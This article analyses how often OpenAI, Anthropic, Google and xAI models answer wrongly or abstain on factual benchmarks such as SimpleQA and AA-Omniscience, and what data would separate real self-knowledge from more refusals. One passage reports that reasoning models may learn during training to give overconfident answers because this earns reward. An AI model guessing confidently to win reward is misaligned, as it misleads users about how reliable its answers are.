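If GPT-5-mini got the same results in both runs on the questions it answered by default, it kept 73% of its right answers and withheld 73% of its wrong ones. Treating the decision to answer as a two-value confidence score gives an AUROC of about 0.73. That is well above chance but near the bottom of the range that Yona, Geva and Matias found for realistic factual questions, so the refusals don't suggest unusual self-knowledge.

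The two tests probably used different settings. In OpenAI's post, the model declined to answer 52% of the questions and still got 22% right, about the same share as GPT-5-mini, which answered nearly all of them. More reasoning time could explain this, since developers can adjust it.

When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was wrong more than half the time. If a correct answer adds 1 point and an error subtracts 1, it scores −4 per 100 questions, far better than o4-mini's −51 but slightly worse than the 0 it would get by refusing every question. Under this scoring, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, and a model that followed this threshold accurately would get most of its answers right. Either OpenAI didn't train gpt-5-thinking-mini to follow such a threshold, or the model overestimates its chances.

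A model could use a SimpleQA question's topic to decide whether to refuse it. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that 119 SimpleQA questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that about a third of all the questions ask for a date. A model that declined every question about small Colombian towns would refuse selectively without checking whether it remembered a particular founding date.

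Grading adds some uncertainty too. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's original grader mark each reply ten times and looked at the replies whose grades varied most. These included hedged replies and replies claiming that the information was hard to find, which the grader sometimes counted as attempts and sometimes as refusals. This inconsistency matters more for a model that refuses half the questions than for one that almost never refuses, but it could hardly account for a fall in wrong answers from 75% to 26%.

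### The larger models rarely refuse

The contrast is much larger for the small models than elsewhere in the family. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published scores, lists results for seven models without web search. The table shows the other five, with refusals and risk calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Risk |
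|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |

Wizwand is a secondary source, but its figures for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini match those in OpenAI's post. Its figures for gpt-5-main are close to those in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports 46% right and 49% wrong for ChatGPT's default model in August.

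Wrong answers fell by six percentage points from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, while right answers rose by one and refusals by five. Withholding 5% of o3's answers at random would have left 51% right and 44% wrong, so gpt-5-thinking did about four points better on both counts. Either well-chosen refusals or slightly better answers could explain this, and the totals don't show which.

Gpt-5-thinking gave 13% fewer wrong answers than its predecessor, gpt-5-main gave 10% fewer, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 65% fewer. Faulty answer keys make the two smaller changes harder to interpret. Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 of the SimpleQA questions and dropped 145 because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. The questions they checked included disproportionately many that leading models got wrong, so the share of such faulty questions in the full test is probably lower. Both models in each comparison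 are also graded against the same faulty keys, which affects their scores more than the difference between them.

The default model soon lost its small gain. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated it to respond better to people in distress. The updated model answered 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 52% incorrectly, the same as GPT-4o.

Lack of self-knowledge can't fully explain why the larger models so rarely refuse to answer. In the 2026 tests described earlier, comparing two of GPT-5's attempts at each question caught most of its wrong answers. GPT-5 therefore produces usable information about its mistakes but doesn't act on it by default.

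The result for the smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, shows how little a comparison between two different models can establish. If someone withheld o4-mini's answers at random until it answered only 42% of the questions, it would get about 10% of all questions right and 32% wrong, almost exactly nano's result. But nano probably knows less than o4-mini, so this match doesn't mean that nano refuses at random. If nano would get 15% of all questions right when it had to answer every one, random refusals would leave it with 6% right, whereas it actually got 11%. If it would get 26% right, random refusals would produce that 11%.

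It makes sense for small models to refuse more often, because they can answer fewer questions correctly. Training could have widened the difference. Che and colleagues showed that a penalty for errors can push a model that is usually wrong towards refusing every question, and one that is usually right towards answering every question. The refusal rates in the GPT-5 family would fit equally well whether OpenAI used the same reward of this kind for every model or trained the small models differently.

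### Errors in ChatGPT's ordinary answers

The 45% and 80% figures claimed at launch come from a different test, which used web search and longer responses. An OpenAI chart breaks down the results. The last column below is approximate and was calculated from the others.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim | Right claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
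| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The advertised reductions match those in the share of responses with at least one major wrong claim. The share of claims that were wrong fell by less, about 26% for gpt-5-main and 65% for gpt-5-thinking. Both measures are valid, but a response can stop counting as erroneous under the advertised measure if it makes fewer claims or its remaining errors are minor.

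Both new models made about 15% fewer claims. Random withholding provides a baseline here too. Randomly cutting o3's responses to the length of gpt-5-thinking's would have reduced wrong claims from about 1.1 to 1.0 per response. gpt-5-thinking made 0.3, so shorter responses explain only about a fifth of the fall.

For gpt-5-main, they explain more than two fifths. On average, its responses contained about 0.4 fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o's, but also 0.9 fewer right ones. Users got more reliable answers that contained less information, and whether that is an improvement depends on how useful the missing claims were.

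The rest of the fall reflects a higher share of correct claims. The models may have searched better, read their sources more carefully, known more, or left out doubtful claims. OpenAI's test with search on can't separate these explanations, because the model can look up what it doesn't remember.

### With and without web search

The public tests of long answers help here because OpenAI ran them with search on and with search off. LongFact has one set of prompts about concepts and another about objects such as people and places, while FActScore uses prompts for biographies. The table combines results from two OpenAI charts, and each figure is the share of claims that were wrong.

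| Test | o3, search on | gpt-5-thinking, search on | o3, search off | gpt-5-thinking, search off | GPT-4o, search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 4.5% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| LongFact, objects | 5.1% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| FActScore | 5.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% | 5.6% |

Web search helped both o3 and gpt-5-thinking, especially with biographies, where it cut their error rates by about three quarters. But o3's error rate was roughly five to six and a half times that of gpt-5-thinking, with or without search. Better use of the web therefore can't be the main reason gpt-5-thinking did better on these tests.

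Greater knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason either. On SimpleQA without search, gpt-5-thinking got only one percentage point more of the questions right than o3, but its error rate in biographies without search was 85% lower. GPT-4o's error rate in biographies was less than a quarter of o3's, even though it got ten percentage points fewer of the SimpleQA questions right.

A likely explanation is that gpt-5-thinking leaves claims it is unsure of out of its long answers, which would be a form of abstention. Each SimpleQA question has a one-fact answer, so the model can't leave that fact out and write about something else. The same model could therefore look cautious in one test and prone to guessing in the other, as GPT-4o-mini did in the studies described earlier.

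However, the charts show only error rates, so confirming this would require counting the right and wrong claims in each biography. If gpt-5-thinking omits doubtful claims, its biographies of obscure people should be noticeably shorter than o3's but contain almost as many right claims. Alternatively, o3 may recall facts well when asked for them one at a time but invent details when it writes at length, in which case gpt-5-thinking may simply write more accurately.

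Comparing GPT-5 only with o3 also exaggerates the progress. OpenAI's results without search show GPT-4o slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking on both parts of LongFact. The default model, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse than GPT-4o on biographies, with 6.9% of its claims wrong against 5.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a similar picture for GPT-4.1, another older model that doesn't reason before replying:

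| Test, search off | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| FActScore | 6.7% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

On LongFact, GPT-5 mainly returned to the error rates of models that don't reason, and on biographies its error rate was lower than theirs. In both cases, o3 was a poor baseline for judging how much hallucination had fallen across OpenAI's models.

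Error rates near 1% also don't hold for every kind of long answer. Asai, a researcher, says in a *Nature* report reposted by Human Progress that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o. GPT-5 still got 39% of its citations wrong.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that reasoning models may learn during training to be "overly confident about an uncertain answer" because this can earn a high reward. This applies the incentive explanation to the company's own models, and it could help explain why o3 did so much worse than GPT-4o on long answers. But OpenAI did not report measuring how much the reward contributed.

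To illustrate GPT-5's greater honesty, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a test of questions about charts. Without the images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. No model could answer the questions in this form, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-5 can detect gaps in its own memory.

OpenAI wrote in its post for developers that GPT-5 was "trained to be more self-aware of its own limitations", but gave no other detail about the method. Neither that post nor the launch post describes a reward for abstaining. In its September post, OpenAI used gpt-5-thinking-mini to illustrate the difference that refusals make, but didn't claim that a new reward produced those refusals. OpenAI could have obtained them with written examples of "I don't know", a penalty for wrong answers, a reward for accurate confidence, or a combination of these.

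The posts also don't compare GPT-5 with a copy trained without whatever change OpenAI made. The new models differ from the old ones in many ways, so comparing gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini can't show that rewarding abstention caused the fall in errors.

OpenAI released a small model that scored two points lower on SimpleQA accuracy than its predecessor, so it was willing to give up some accuracy for fewer errors in that model. In its larger models, which attract more attention on leaderboards, accuracy rose slightly and refusals stayed rare. We would expect this difference if accuracy scores influence developers' choices, as the incentive explanation holds, but Xing's objection that users won't put up with frequent refusals would also explain it.

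## Do other developers' models and independent tests show the same pattern?

OpenAI's launch figures compare its new models only with its own older ones. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, gives different developers' models the same questions and instructions in its AA-Omniscience test.

Jackson and colleagues' 6,000 questions cover 42 topics. The models have no search tool and must reply with only the answer. The researchers invite the models to say when they don't know or need more context or tools, but mention no penalty, so the models can't work out from the instructions how confident they should be before answering. Moon found that wording alone can change how often a model refuses, so the refusal rates below may hold only for this prompt.

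A second language model grades the replies. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. If the tested model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, that counts as a refusal.

GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Jackson and colleagues then tested them on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult, with few questions that are easy for leading models. Error rates are therefore probably much higher than in everyday use. At the launch in November 2025, 33 of the 36 models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

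### Knowing more or refusing more

The published results give each model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which here means wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't get right. The share of all questions answered wrongly is therefore

wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

On the remaining questions, the models either refused or gave partly correct answers. The published rates don't separate these two outcomes, so the tables below group them under "Neither". Risk is calculated from right and wrong answers only.

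| Model at launch | Right | Wrong | Neither | Risk | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% | 26% | −6 |

Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest on the index (accuracy minus error rate) because it left more questions unanswered, even though it got fewer right than xAI's Grok 4 or GPT-5. Grok 4 also scored above zero, but mainly because it answered more questions correctly. GPT-5 matched Grok 4's accuracy but scored about ten points lower because it guessed more often.

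Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models tested, yet more than half of its answers were wrong. It must be the one model that attempted only 42% of the questions. Every other model attempted at least 65%, and if Haiku had attempted that many, more than a quarter of its replies would have to be partly correct. So Haiku refused 58% of the questions and gave partly correct answers to about 4%.

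These totals allow a rough check on whether a model refused at random. Random refusals don't change risk, so a model that refused at random would be right just as often if it had to answer everything. Claude 4.1 Opus would then have got about 54% of all the questions right. GPT-5 would have got only 51% right even if it had known the answer to every question in its "Neither" column. Opus is unlikely to have known more than that, so it probably refused mostly questions it would have got wrong. If Haiku had refused at random, it would have known the answers to about 40% of the questions, as many as the most accurate models got right, which is very unlikely for a small model.

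The check can't show how well a model chose which questions to refuse, or what it based those choices on. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A model could therefore refuse selectively just by declining more questions in its weak fields.

As in the GPT-5 family, Anthropic's smaller model, Haiku, refused more than its larger one. But small models don't always refuse more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b guessed far more than Haiku, with about the same accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size among open models, but that hallucination rates don't consistently fall.

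### Fewer errors from better answers

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead days after the launch with an index of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its hallucination rate at 88%, the same as that of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a source gives only the index and the hallucination rate, the accuracy follows from

accuracy = (index + rate) / (1 + rate)

with the index written as a fraction. For Gemini 3 Pro this gives about 54% right and 41% wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked just below GPT-5 on accuracy, so it got at most 39% right and at least 54% wrong. The newer model therefore made far fewer errors while leaving about as few questions unanswered. It simply knew more of the answers, although an unchanged hallucination rate suggests that nothing had improved.

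GPT-5.5 is a similar case. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports an accuracy of 57%, the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That works out to 37% of responses being wrong and 6% being neither right nor wrong. Compared with GPT-5, wrong answers fell by 12 percentage points and right answers rose by 18, but the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%. Artificial Analysis also attributes most of GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 to knowledge.

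The next table covers models tested after the launch on the original 6,000 questions. The shares for the two Gemini models and Opus 4.7 come from the formula above and could be off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Risk | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 6% | 43% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 29% | 50% | 33 |
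| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 30% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% | 73% | 43 |

Anthropic's larger models also improved without answering less. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Opus 4.7, the share of right answers rose by ten percentage points and the share of wrong ones fell by eleven, while the share of responses that were neither hardly changed. Better answers alone could explain these changes, but so could a mixture of new knowledge and better-chosen refusals, because a model can refuse the same number of questions but not the same ones.

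The hallucination rate can be misleading. Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, has twice the rate of Opus 4.7 but a lower risk. It gave a right or wrong answer to about 91% of the questions, compared with 65% for Opus 4.7. About four fifths of the net increase was right answers, and wrong answers rose by only about four points. The rate doubled because it covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and Fable 5.1 had so few of those. Its label on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard also mentions a "fallback", which suggests that another model may have answered some of the questions.

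GPT-5.5 may be able to recognize its mistakes even though it rarely refuses to answer. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues' two-attempt check removed about 68% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. If the check worked equally well for GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, the model would answer 49% of the questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, for an index of 37, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33. This extrapolates from a different model and different questions, but it shows how much a model that rarely refuses might gain just by choosing which answers to withhold.

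### Fewer errors from more refusals

The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. This time the newer model did answer less. Wrong answers fell from 41% to 22% of all questions, responses that were neither right nor wrong rose from 6% to 22%, and right answers rose by only a point or two.

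If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld answers at random until it answered as few questions as Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would have had about 44% right and 34% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of right answers was 11 points higher than that, and its share of wrong answers was 11 points lower. If the two models knew exactly the same things, almost every additional refusal must have replaced a wrong answer. That is unlikely, because even in the best results from the training experiments described earlier, usually only 70% to 92% of refusals replaced wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably lost some right answers by refusing and made up for them by getting other questions right.

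OpenAI's models changed in the same way five months after GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by four points.

The announcement doesn't give either model's accuracy, but Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard gives Astra index scores of 44 and 43 at two slightly lower settings. If Astra also scored about 43 at the highest setting, the shares are roughly as follows.

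| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 39% | 3% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answers withheld at random | 49% | 33% | 19% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 19% | 19% | 24% |

On these estimates, wrong answers fell by about 19 percentage points, while right answers rose by four points and refusals and partly correct answers together rose by 15. Even if Astra had been right on only 55% of the questions, wrong answers would still have halved, from about 45% to 23%, and refusals would still account for most of the change.

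So Astra "hallucinates half as much", as Artificial Analysis puts it, mainly because it leaves more questions unanswered. It seems to have chosen those questions well. If it had refused at random, its results would imply that it could get about 76% of all the questions right when forced to answer, compared with at most 61% for Sol.

Astra and Fable 5.1 also had almost the same index, although Fable 5.1 got about five more questions right per 100 and about five more wrong. These differences cancel out because the penalty for an error is 1, the same as the credit for a right answer. A user would prefer Astra if they weigh errors more heavily than this, and Fable 5.1 if they weigh them less heavily.

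Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its general ranking, the Intelligence Index, some time after releasing it, so guessing can now lower a model's place in a ranking that developers watch. The rise in refusals by Google's and OpenAI's models fits the incentive explanation, that developers follow the scores. But GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 were in the same ranking and still answered nearly everything. The scores also can't show whether Google or OpenAI rewarded abstention in training or got the refusals some other way.

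### The October 2026 leaderboard

The newest results come from version 1.1 of the benchmark and can't be combined with the older ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed the easiest questions and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, corrected others and changed the grading model. Most models score lower on the new version, but Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. A difference of a few points between versions is therefore not evidence about a model.

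The table combines the leading results on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, where the index is now called Net Score, with calculated shares.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 53% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

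The limits for Opus 5.5 come from its rank. A slightly lower reasoning setting of the same model came third on accuracy with 66%, so the setting in the table scored at most 66%. With a Net Score of 48, it therefore answered at most 18% of questions incorrectly. It beat Fable 5.1 by making fewer mistakes, even though it got fewer questions right.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got nine fewer questions right per 100 than Fable 5.1, but also 17 fewer wrong. Of the questions it answered, it got about 7% wrong. Random refusals can't explain this. If Carbon had refused at random, it would get about 93% right when made to answer every question, but the most accurate model on the leaderboard gets 68%.

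How well Carbon chose which questions to refuse depends on the share of questions it would have got right if forced to answer. If that share was 68%, the same as Fable 5.1's accuracy, then about 75% of its refusals replaced wrong answers, compared with 32% if it had refused at random. If the share was only 60%, about 96% did, compared with 40% at random. Both results are much better than chance, but for every 100 questions, Carbon would withhold nine right answers in the first case and one in the second.

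Fable 5.1 might do as well as Carbon if an outside filter removed some of its answers. The filter would have to remove 79% of Fable 5.1's wrong answers and only 14% of its right ones. Treated as a two-value confidence score, such a filter would have an AUROC of about 0.83, near the top of the range that Yona, Geva and Matias found for factual questions. Carbon may therefore have unusually good self-knowledge, or it may be able to answer more questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but decline many of them.

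### When only the rate is known

A low hallucination rate can mean very little without an accuracy figure. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. A 1% rate requires a model to refuse or only partly answer 99% of the questions it doesn't get right. A model that small probably gets few questions right, so it must refuse almost everything.

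xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on an earlier copy of the leaderboard, at 17%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. Its accuracy is missing, but its index can't have been higher than the 33 with which Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place. That limits it to about 43% right and leaves at least 47% of the questions in neither group. Grok 4 left only 22% there. Unless Grok 4.20 gave an extraordinary number of partly correct answers, it made fewer errors while answering much less.

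Grok 4.20's rate of 17% does not show whether it chose its refusals well. If it got 39% of the questions right, as Grok 4 did, it got about 10% wrong and chose its refusals very well. If it got only 15% right, it got about 14% wrong, so nearly half of its answers were mistakes, about the same share as for Grok 4. Random refusing could have produced that result.

The same problem affects Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest rate on the October leaderboard, at 4%. Argon's Net Score isn't among the top three, so it can be at most 46. Argon therefore got no more than about 49% of the questions right, and about half or more of its responses were neither right nor wrong. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gave at least nine fewer right answers per 100 questions and at most three fewer wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as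 a right answer does good.

Announcements that a new model "hallucinates less" leave the same gap when they give only a percentage reduction. Adding the model's accuracy doesn't always fill it. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, accuracy and the hallucination rate together show that errors fell while coverage stayed about the same or rose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, the same two figures show that coverage fell and that chance alone doesn't explain the improvement, but they can't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

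### What developers would have to publish

We don't know what share of questions GPT-6 Astra would get right if it had to answer all of them, so the left-hand column of the table gives three invented values. The table uses the shares estimated above, 62% right, 19% wrong and 19% neither, and assumes that the last group are all refusals.

| Right if forced to answer | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Refusals that replace wrong answers | By chance |
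|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 2 per 100 | 17 per 100 | 89% | 36% |
| 70% | 8 per 100 | 11 per 100 | 58% | 30% |
| 76% | 14 per 100 | 5 per 100 | 26% | 24% |

The published scores could come from either a model that is excellent at recognizing its mistakes or one that knows a great deal but refuses almost at random. The bottom row is unlikely because it would make Astra far more knowledgeable than any other model on that leaderboard, but the middle row is plausible.

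A developer could settle the matter by publishing, for the new model and the one it replaces:

- the shares of right, partly right, wrong and refused questions, all out of the same total
- the same shares when the model must answer every question, with the results for each question, so that readers can see what each refusal replaced
- the older model's errors at matched coverage, after a good confidence estimator has withheld its most doubtful answers
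- the exact prompt and reasoning setting, and whether the model could search the web or pass the question to another model

Comparing errors at matched coverage is the most important of these for a claim about self-knowledge. If GPT-5.6 Sol with a two-attempt check made as few errors as Astra at the same coverage, Astra's refusals would not require any information that the older model lacked. If Astra still made fewer errors, that could be because its answers are better, and the results for each question would show how much of the difference this explains.

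None of this requires a developer to reveal its training methods or model weights. The second item requires only rerunning the same test with a prompt that forbids refusing, like the one Kalai and colleagues used on GPT-5-mini. Some models may still decline some questions, but the remaining gap would be small if they behave as GPT-5-mini did.

Outsiders could do part of this themselves, because Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the original questions, chosen so that models score about the same on them as on the full set. Artificial Analysis has also published questions from the new version, and across 86 models the Net Scores on public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average. With 600 questions, an error rate of 20% has a margin of about three points either way, which is small enough to distinguish the top and bottom rows of the table but too large to compare individual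 topics. Testing whether models simply refuse their weak subjects would therefore require the private questions. Developers may also train on published questions, and a model that had memorized the answers would appear to know more and refuse less than it does elsewhere.
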